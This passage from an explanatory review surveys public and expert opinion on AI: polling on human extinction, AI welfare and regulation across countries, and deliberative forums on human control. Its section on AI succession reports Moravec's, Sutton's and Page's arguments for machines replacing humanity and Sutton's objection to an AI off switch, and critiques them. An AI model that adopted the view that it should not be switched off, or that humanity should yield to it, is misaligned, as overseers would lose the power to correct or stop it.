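Twenty-three percent of adults said that the potential extinction of humanity was a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI, but it would be a mistake to count them as content to see humanity end. Some of them presumably think it won't happen. The scale also seems to have confused people, since between 22% and 24% chose "bad" for each item on the list. Asked to rate "potential extinction of humanity" from "very good" to "very bad", someone could easily tick "very bad" because extinction would be very bad.

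### Would human extinction be bad?

AI could replace humans without killing anyone. People might survive under AI that had become the dominant intelligent life, or they might have fewer children each generation until nobody was left. The second path would still end in human extinction, and psychologists have studied what people think about extinction.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% said the same in two American samples and a Chinese one, each with fewer than 260 people. Another 7% to 9% said extinction in the next 100 years would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. Support for AI succeeding humanity could be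 higher than 7% to 9%, because the question didn't include anything that would come after humanity. Some people who called extinction bad might answer differently if they expected humanity to leave something behind.

Participants' reasons for thinking extinction would be bad hint at how much an AI successor might change their view. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. An AI civilisation that kept the libraries and continued the science would preserve the progress. It could fulfil the duty only if AI systems count as future generations. Participants on average still thought extinction would be bad if it were painless.

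Schubert and colleagues also tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst, but they can disagree about which step down is bigger. Going from no deaths to 80% adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%. Anyone who thinks the final step is bigger must therefore care about something besides the number killed, such as the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

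The researchers asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States several versions of this question. The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the final step was bigger.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further details | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
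| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any surviving humanity goes on to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Without prompting, about four in five people thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more than the end of humanity. Thinking about zebras seems to have helped people look past the individual deaths. The promise of a wonderful future, without war, crime or depression, changed people's answers the most. That promise may not explain the whole effect, because only that version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

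Philosophers are divided along similar lines. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts views of extinction into three groups: it is only as bad as the way it happens, it is worse than that because of the future it prevents, or it would be for the best. Most participants judged extinction by its death toll unless the researchers had described a future worth having.

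In every version, the world without humans had no successor in it, so these results don't show what people would think of a good one. AI systems that enjoyed a happy and cultured future might make up for part of the loss if that kind of future is what people mind losing, but they wouldn't if people mind losing humans themselves.

There is some evidence that people would mind humans dying out. In the sterility version nobody dies, yet 83% of British and 92% of American participants ranked the outcomes in the expected order, with universal sterility last. This version comes closest to a peaceful succession, but being made sterile is itself a harm, and people might feel differently about choosing not to have children.

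*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. People preferred that humanity last 300,000 years with one million people alive at a time, rather than 300 years with one billion. Both options contained 300 billion years of human life and the same total happiness, so people seem to want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare of its members. They might still see AI descendants as a way for humanity to continue. A researcher could test this by adding to Parfit's three outcomes a fourth in which people die out peacefully and conscious AI systems carry on their culture.

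Some caution is warranted because the British participants in the Parfit study and the American ones in the 2026 paper came from Prolific. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 36% of the American Prolific sample had no religion, compared with 22% of a more representative sample. Religious people may well differ from others on whether it would be acceptable for humanity to end.

People can also think extinction is bad without wanting governments to make preventing it their top priority. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, and preventing extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% to deserve top priority.

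The researchers tried to change this by first asking some participants how likely an event that killed everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This question lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how people weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other concerns. A short course in multiplying an event's probability by its stakes didn't shift their priorities either.

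### The case for a successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early and unusually blunt advocate of machines succeeding humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and looked forward to it. In *Robot* (1999), he called future machines our children and argued that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

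Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, also compares AI systems to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says parents wouldn't want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing, yet people assume that they should have one for AI. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Most American voters told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted this kind of off switch for AI.

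Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

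He concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by it. People can then choose whether to see these beings as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear.

Google co-founder Larry Page is said to hold a similar view, but the evidence is second-hand. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark says Page also accused Musk of "speciesism", or treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

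The charge of speciesism is the most serious of these arguments. If people matter because they think, feel and care for each other, it seems arbitrary to deny the same importance to a machine that does all three. Utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the world as possible, can go further and favor the machine. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* explains that if AI systems could get more pleasure than people out of each watt of power, utilitarianism would require giving them the resources, even at people's expense.

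That essay treats the conclusion as a reason to distrust utilitarianism. Critics had made the same complaint decades earlier with the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from resources that the theory would give it everyone else's share. You can reject speciesism and still reject this conclusion, just as you can believe that your neighbour's children matter as much as yours without being obliged to give them your house.

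The comparison with children is also limited, because most parents hope their children will outlive them but don't accept being killed by them. Sutton's four steps, even if they are all correct, only describe what will happen. They give no reason to welcome it or hasten it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to stop seeing the doctor.

Another reply is that nobody knows how to produce the successor that proponents have in mind. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, sets out several objections, which a commenter condensed into slogans. One was "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Others were that humanity has great potential left and that later generations should decide. The essay is mainly about why the idea of replacing humanity might spread. It argues that AI risk is painful to think about, and that calling humanity's replacement desirable,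 heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. This may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

Some people would accept an AI successor only if it met certain conditions. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor". In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether the AI systems would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and have art, philosophy and curiosity. He points out that even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would study physics, because that would help it make them, but it would have no such reason to make music.

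Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, set a stricter condition. They hold that humans have absolute value and should be preserved, but that if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity to the brink of extinction, it might be useful to plan for a successor that could pass on that value. Their argument treats AI as a backup for humanity and doesn't support replacing people who could have survived.

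In the comments on *Alignment and Succession*, a LessWrong post critical of AI succeeding humans, one defender of succession agreed that many versions of it are obviously bad and that people should think very carefully before doing anything irreversible. They objected only to ruling out every version now. Since this view sees no hurry, its holders disagree fairly little in practice with people who want AI kept under control for the foreseeable future, and much more with anyone who would let AI replace humans on the present timetable.

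Many people would doubt that AI could meet Alexander's condition about consciousness. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study by Ladak and Caviola in which 44% of participants believed that AI can never have feelings, 31% were uncertain and 25% thought it possible. To someone in the 44%, a world of AI systems would contain no one who feels anything, even if it had good music. A later section compares the public's answers with those AI researchers gave to similar questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

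### How many AI researchers want this?

There is no reliable figure for how many people accept being replaced by AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has written that, from memory, more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% argued that it would be a good thing, which together make roughly one in ten. But these were people he happened to meet, and those willing to discuss extinction with him may not be typical of the field. Some may also have been arguing for the sake of it.

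In remarks that Futurism reprints, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said, "The number of people who hold that belief is small," though he gave no figure. He added that they hold positions of great influence.

Public debate shows little sign of widespread support for AI replacing humans. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superhuman AI can't be controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But guests may not voice an unpopular opinion on a podcast. It would be easy to ask researchers in a private survey whether they would accept replacement.

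### Concern for AI's welfare

People who think AI could matter morally don't necessarily accept being replaced by it. The best evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies whose interests society takes into account, has used it since 2021 to ask Americans about AI, especially AI that can feel.

By 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, while 38% supported giving it legal rights. Americans were also asked that year about protecting AI and about restricting it:

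| Statement or policy, 2023 | Support |
|---|---|
| People must not cause language models unnecessary suffering, if the models become able to suffer | 68% |
| Campaigns against the exploitation of AI | 53% |
| Welfare standards for robots and AI | 43% |
| A global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI | 70% |
| A ban on AI that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI | 64% |

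If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% (68% + 63% − 100%) wanted both to spare AI from suffering and to ban AI smarter than humans.

These views are compatible. Someone who fears that AI might suffer has a good reason not to create AI that can, just as someone can object to breeding dogs that can barely breathe without being hostile to dogs. For this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050. Legal rights are harder to reconcile with human control, because it would be hard to lawfully switch off an AI system that had a right to exist. That may be one reason far more people support treating AI with respect than giving it legal rights.

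The AIMS percentages overstate how many adults agree. The published comparison of survey waves leaves out people who answered "no opinion", so the share of all adults who agree is smaller. People's tendency to agree with statements also inflates the figures. In the 2023 survey, 71% were in favour of regulation that slows AI development when asked about support, but 37% were opposed when asked about opposition, which adds up to 108%.

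In the main AIMS survey, support for banning sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The 70% in the table comes from a separate AIMS questionnaire, also from 2023, and is eight points higher than the main survey's result that year. That gap is as large as the main survey's whole rise from 2021 to 2024, so support for a ban is clearly high but may not have grown much. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran the survey again in 2025.

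AIMS also covers merging with machines, the gentlest form of succession. In 2023, 71% of Americans supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's survey two years later, 53% called "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" a good reason to build superhuman AI. AIMS didn't define its terms, and "hybrid" may make people think of a film monster, while "expanding capabilities" may suggest a better memory. Proponents of merging would probably win more support with the second description, though that support might fall once people asked what the procedure involved.

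Most people who want these bans don't seem to oppose AI itself. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that about 27% of Americans thought creating AI was wrong whatever its benefits, while half disagreed.

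## How do views differ between countries?

Feelings about AI differ a lot from country to country. Support for regulating it seems to differ less, though the evidence for that is weaker than it first looks. Most of the detailed polling on human control is American, and Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI.

### How people feel about AI

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, and 5,023 Americans in June. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) contains the results, ten of which are below.

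| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | Online or phone |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | In person |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | Phone |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | In person |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | In person |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% | In person |
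| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | Phone |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | In person |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | In person |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | Phone |

Americans were about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI. Low concern did not always mean enthusiasm, since a quarter of Indians gave no answer and most South Koreans had mixed feelings. South Korea and Israel were the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

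Gallup's 2026 results appear to contradict Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Opinion probably didn't improve that much in a year, and the two pollsters asked different questions. Pew asked about the *growing* use of AI, and someone can like the AI they have and still be uneasy about getting more of it. Pew also offered a middle answer, which was the most common choice in 15 countries. The pollsters agree more closely on where people are worried. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries.

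The widest gaps appear in the AI Monitor, an online survey by Ipsos. In the 2024 edition, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on Ipsos, Pew and several other surveys from 2024 to 2026, also finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic and that North America and Europe are more sceptical.

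A country's ranking can depend heavily on the survey. Brazil was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey, but GZERO Media (2026) lists it with Nigeria, Vietnam and India as the four most hopeful about AI's effect on society in a June 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The two surveys asked different questions, and Brazilians may worry about AI in their own lives but still expect their country to benefit. The ages of the people interviewed could matter just as much. In Pew's survey, 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. A younger sample would make Brazil look much less concerned, but it would hardly change the American result, because the age gap there was only seven points.

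### Support for regulation

The best evidence on regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through online panels run by the survey company Dynata. They asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

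| Country | Mainly concerned about AI (Pew, 2025) | Support for regulation, 1 to 7 | Effective sample for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | not surveyed | 5.59 | about 1,930 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 | about 440 |
| United States | 50% | 5.40 | about 1,910 |
| Germany | 29% | 5.30 | about 1,960 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | about 1,180 |
| South Africa | 30% | 5.07 | about 310 |
| India | 19% | 4.77 | about 310 |

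On average, people in every country support regulation. Germans support it about as strongly as Brazilians do, although far fewer Germans are mainly concerned about AI.

To test whether support for regulation really varies less than general feeling, one can ask how much of the variation between individuals comes from differences between countries:

share between countries = variance of the country averages ÷ total variance between individuals.

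Nationality matters roughly twice as much for how people feel about AI as for whether they want it regulated. In the six countries covered by both surveys, counted equally, differences between countries account for about 5% of the variation in whether people are mainly concerned (0.0120 ÷ 0.230), or about 4% if people who gave no answer are excluded. They account for about 2% of the variation in support for regulation (0.062 ÷ 2.89).

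That fits the idea that the demand for rules is more universal than the worry, but I wouldn't lean on it heavily.

Online panels in different countries may resemble each other more than whole populations do, because they miss many of the same kinds of people. Careless answers also add random variation within each country, which makes the differences between countries look smaller. Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same respondents whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, so their data alone allow a fairer test.

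In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The survey was conducted between November 2024 and January 2025.

Differences between countries can be small even on questions about particular uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Country accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation, and the rest was among people within the same country.

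### What people choose when they have to choose

Agreeing that AI needs regulation commits nobody to much, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment. They showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal had three features, which the researchers varied at random:

- It aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
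- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

People picked the proposal they preferred in each pair. The features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choice.

Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That understates the preference a little, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When one offered safety and the other innovation, the split works out at roughly 60 to 40. This is a clear preference but not an overwhelming one. Simply appearing first on the screen gave a proposal an advantage about half as large. (The order didn't bias the results, since safety proposals appeared first as often as second.)

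The preference for regulation aimed at safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China, which had the highest support for regulation, the preference was too small to distinguish from chance, at least in the main analysis.

People in different countries also disagreed about who should write the rules. Those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to technology firms, most strongly in China. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The overall preference for governments was only about three points, and it was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of pairs than in the first. So people must have had hardly any preference on average when they started the task, and may have formed one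 as they went along.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules over national ones. People in China favoured national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This could be a problem for any international agreement on keeping AI under control, because it would most need to bind China and the United States, where support for international rules was weakest.

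Countries also differ over which foreign powers they trust to regulate AI. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But 79% of Nigerians, 64% of Indonesians, 61% of Kenyans and 57% of South Africans trusted China, compared with 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese. When Pew repeated the survey in 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among those who trusted China most, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

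### Human control outside the United States

Wanting AI regulated is different from wanting people to be able to overrule it or shut it down. For example, a rule that makes companies label AI-generated pictures is regulation, but it doesn't give people more control over AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's safety option comes closer to measuring support for human control, but respondents could take "AI harms" to mean a biased hiring program as easily as a system nobody can stop.

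In January 2025 YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. TIME reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, so at least 47% supported both. As in America, more people wanted proof of safety than a ban. British support for a ban may also depend heavily on the alternative offered, as American support did.

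The Public First poll is the most direct evidence here for India, Africa and Latin America, since it included India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico. GZERO Media reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns across the 15 countries, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". It doesn't give figures for individual countries. Nigerians and Indians were among the most hopeful respondents, so they may not have shared this fear to the same degree as Canadians or the French.

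The Global Dialogues also include people from these regions, but too few in each country to show what Kenyans or Mexicans think.

China is the biggest gap in the evidence. Pew's 2025 survey didn't cover it, and the Chinese evidence from Lundgren and Tallberg concerns regulation by the state. Respondents there could give government regulation of AI the same high score whether they were thinking of shutdown powers, keeping foreign chatbots out, or stopping scams.

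### Why countries differ

Income is the most obvious explanation. People in poorer countries may expect more from AI, such as medical advice where doctors are scarce, and have fewer office jobs to lose. The 2026 Pew survey supports this. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) adds that people there are more likely to expect job losses.

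The 2025 figures show a much weaker link between income and concern. On average, 36% of people were mainly concerned about AI in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones. Most of that gap comes from people in middle-income countries who gave no answer. When everyone who gave no answer is excluded, the averages are 37% and 35%. Concern varied far more among the high-income countries themselves, from 16% to 50%. The 2026 survey added poorer countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, which may be why income mattered more in that survey. The Philippines is one exception to the pattern. It is a middle-income country in Southeast Asia, a supposedly optimistic region, but it had the highest concern on all three of the questions that Bautista and colleagues examined.

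Trust in government predicts concern about AI somewhat better. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and few were mainly concerned about AI, while only 22% of Greeks trusted theirs and 47% were mainly concerned. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between trust and concern is about −0.5. It weakens to roughly −0.35 without India and Greece, and some countries don't fit the pattern. In Australia, 65% trusted their country to regulate AI, but 49% were mainly concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey. The causation could also run the other way, since people who like AI have less reason to fear that their government will mishandle it.

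Trust in government doesn't seem to explain why people want AI regulated, however. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were no more or less likely to support regulating AI. Those who saw AI as risky, and those who knew more about it, were more supportive.

Experience is harder to judge, because what holds within a country can fail between countries. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If familiarity worked the same way between countries, the countries that had heard most about AI should be the most excited. But 47% of Americans had heard a lot and half of them were mainly concerned,

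 while in Japan the figures were 53% and 28%, and in Brazil 22% and 48%. Hearing about AI is also only a rough stand-in for using it.

Media coverage may matter too. A country whose newspapers cover layoffs and lawsuits could well become gloomier than one whose newspapers cover new hospitals, but these surveys offer little way to check. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question about news sources only to catch careless respondents, with instructions to ignore the question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok".

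### Traps in comparing countries

About 39% of respondents failed that attention check, ranging from 28% in South Africa to 53% in India. People who click at random pull their country's average towards the midpoint of 4, but this can't explain much of the gap between India's low support for regulation and support in the United States, where 44% also failed. The experiment's results hardly changed when the researchers dropped everyone who failed.

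Online panels are a bigger problem in poorer countries because they reach only people who are online and willing to take surveys. In the Indian sample, 58% had a high level of education and 5% a low one. To correct for this, Dynata counted some Indians' answers about 60 times as heavily as others'. This left the 2,060 Indian interviews only about as precise as 310 equally weighted ones, so the Indian average of 4.77 has a margin of error of about ±0.2. Weighting also works only if the few less-educated Indians on an online panel think like the hundreds of millions who aren't on one. Pew avoided this by interviewing in person in India, Kenya, Nigeria and seven other countries, though some people may be less frank with an interviewer.

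Translation can change survey answers without anyone noticing. A common Chinese word for regulation, *jianguan*, combines "supervise" and "manage". If a questionnaire uses it, Chinese respondents may be agreeing to something broader than German respondents have in mind. "Concerned" is also hard to translate, because in English it can mean anything from mildly interested to frightened.

People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated all of Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals higher than people elsewhere did, including proposals with opposite aims. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to differences in how people habitually answer surveys. The same habit may have raised China's score on whether AI needs regulation, so its first place in the table means little. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals avoids this problem because they can't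 prefer both, and in those choices China no longer stood out as cautious.

Finally, some people can't safely say what they think. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly. They also ran a list experiment, in which one group says how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and another group does the same with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with that statement. By this method, support was between 50% and 70%.

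AI is a less dangerous subject in China than the Communist Party, and many Chinese people may be sincerely enthusiastic about it. But the government both promotes and regulates AI, so cautious respondents have a reason to say they approve of both AI and its regulation. Researchers could use a list experiment to ask whether citizens should be able to overrule an AI system that the government uses. People in China may find this the hardest question about human control to answer openly.

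## What do people conclude after learning and deliberating?

People who learn about AI and discuss it with others usually like it more afterward, but they still want control over it. This is some evidence that ignorance isn't the main reason large majorities favor control in polls, since learning should otherwise shrink those majorities. The evidence comes from a handful of exercises, several of them run with AI companies, and it concerns chatbots, agents and gadgets far more than superhuman AI.

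### Agents that need approval

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll on AI agents. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, the discussions took place online, and academics and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions.

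Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if the agents had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that ask about cultural norms to ones that guess them from someone's location or language.

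Neither account gives percentages or separates American from Indian participants, a serious omission because Americans are far more worried about AI than Indians are. The accounts also don't show that the discussions changed anyone's mind. Participants may already have been willing to accept risky uses with an approval step, an option few polls offer. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey on agents, most people preferred agents that ask permission, even though they hadn't deliberated.

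### Glasses that decide when to record

Another forum that month shows more clearly how opinions change. Meta, which sells AI glasses, worked with the same Stanford lab to bring together 319 Americans to discuss what such glasses should be allowed to record. The table uses figures from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). The last two columns leave out people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer.

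| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Before, of those with a view | After, of those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I control when the AI is processing, and it records only when I tell it to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81% | 87% |
| The glasses work out what to record, but ask me first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 49% | 48% |
| The glasses are always processing and decide for themselves | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21% | 17% |

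Support for full user control of AI glasses rose by 13 points, but only by about half as much among people with a view. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, or from 63% to 76% among those with a view. Participants made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled people who need the glasses to interpret their surroundings. They gave similar answers when asked to imagine a world ten years from now in which many people wear AI glasses.

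Requests for permission persuaded hardly anyone, which seems inconsistent with the Industry-Wide Forum. A likely reason is that the two kinds of request come at different points. Dana, the freight dispatcher, might gladly let an agent rebook a late lorry if it checks with her first, since she gave it the job, but glasses that ask whether to record her conversation have already been listening to it.

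Participants also wanted limits on users. In public settings, 67.9% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses, but 64.5% opposed having no rules, so at least 32% held both views. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide how the glasses are used there rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. After the discussions, support for letting the AI assistant decide was below 20% in public, private and work settings.

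The lab surveyed a control group that didn't deliberate, but its report compares the two groups only before the event. Some of the change could therefore come from answering the same questions twice.

Participants learned more about what AI terms mean than about how AI works. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%, while the share who knew what data language models use went from 12% to 13%. People can object to being filmed on a bus without knowing how a model learns, but that knowledge would help a lot in judging whether developers can keep a superhuman system under control.

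### Meta's earlier forums

Meta and Stanford had already held two forums on generative AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. A year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, using background materials that described the benefits and drawbacks of 19 proposals.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports the 2024 results from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Most participants valued transparency and consent, and they were less comfortable with AI agents completing tasks without their knowledge. They wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than rely on a default setting or a single request for consent. They also liked AI that asks clarifying questions before producing anything.

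At the same time, participants agreed less with the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive. They seem to have grown more comfortable with agents taking the initiative while still wanting to see and steer what the agents do.

General opinion of AI improved in every country at each of these Meta forums. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by between 1 point (South Africa) and 12 points (Turkey). Among Americans, it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% at the 2025 forum on glasses. The Americans in 2025 were therefore less positive after deliberating than those in 2023 were beforehand. They were different people discussing different products, but the comparison suggests that a forum changes opinion little compared with how much two years of news and experience can.

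### "AI, good servant, bad master"

The citizens' assembly of French-speaking Switzerland had no company behind it, and its members chose their own issues. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they recruited people:

1. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, and each person received a letter inviting them to fill in a questionnaire.
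2. 734 people answered, about one in ten.
3. 177 of them said they were interested in the assembly and free for all four days.
4. A weighted lottery picked 40. It adjusted each volunteer's chances so that the group would come close to targets for age, sex, education and political views.

The questionnaire in EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* measured opinion before anyone deliberated. Among respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative. Seventy per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 68% chose privacy and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

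The 40 members met over two weekends in November 2025. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL centre, explained the history of AI, how it works, what it takes to build, and Swiss AI projects. Two members of the national parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ also spoke. The members then narrowed eight clusters of issues to five and drafted proposals in groups. The whole assembly debated the proposals and voted on them where necessary.

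The motto comes from the preamble to their report. It explains that the members don't support AI taking decisions in their place and want limits on AI systems' "autonomous decision-making capacity". But this isn't one of the 20 proposals. Four of those bear on control, if one reads the word generously:

- a new federal office to define and carry out a national strategy on AI
- legislation and an independent audit body to check that AI meets ethical standards
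- commissions, audits and further citizens' assemblies to check whether the strategy is working
- a right for authors to refuse to let AI use or modify their work.

These would give people more power over the organisations that build and use AI. None would require a human to make the final decision, or ensure that somebody can overrule a system or switch it off. (The English translation seems to list only 19 proposals, so one may be missing.) Most of the others deal with education, retraining, labels for human-made work, cybercrime and funding for local clubs, which the members hoped would keep people meeting in person. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", though "meaningful human control" fits the preamble much better than the proposals.

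The preamble grew out of spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly. There is no sign that members disagreed with it, and they rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11. But the motto was never tested against the questions a proposal would face, such as which decisions it covers and who would enforce it.

The members wanted AI kept as a servant, even though they reported feeling more favourable towards it at the end than at the start.

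### Who gives up four days to talk about AI?

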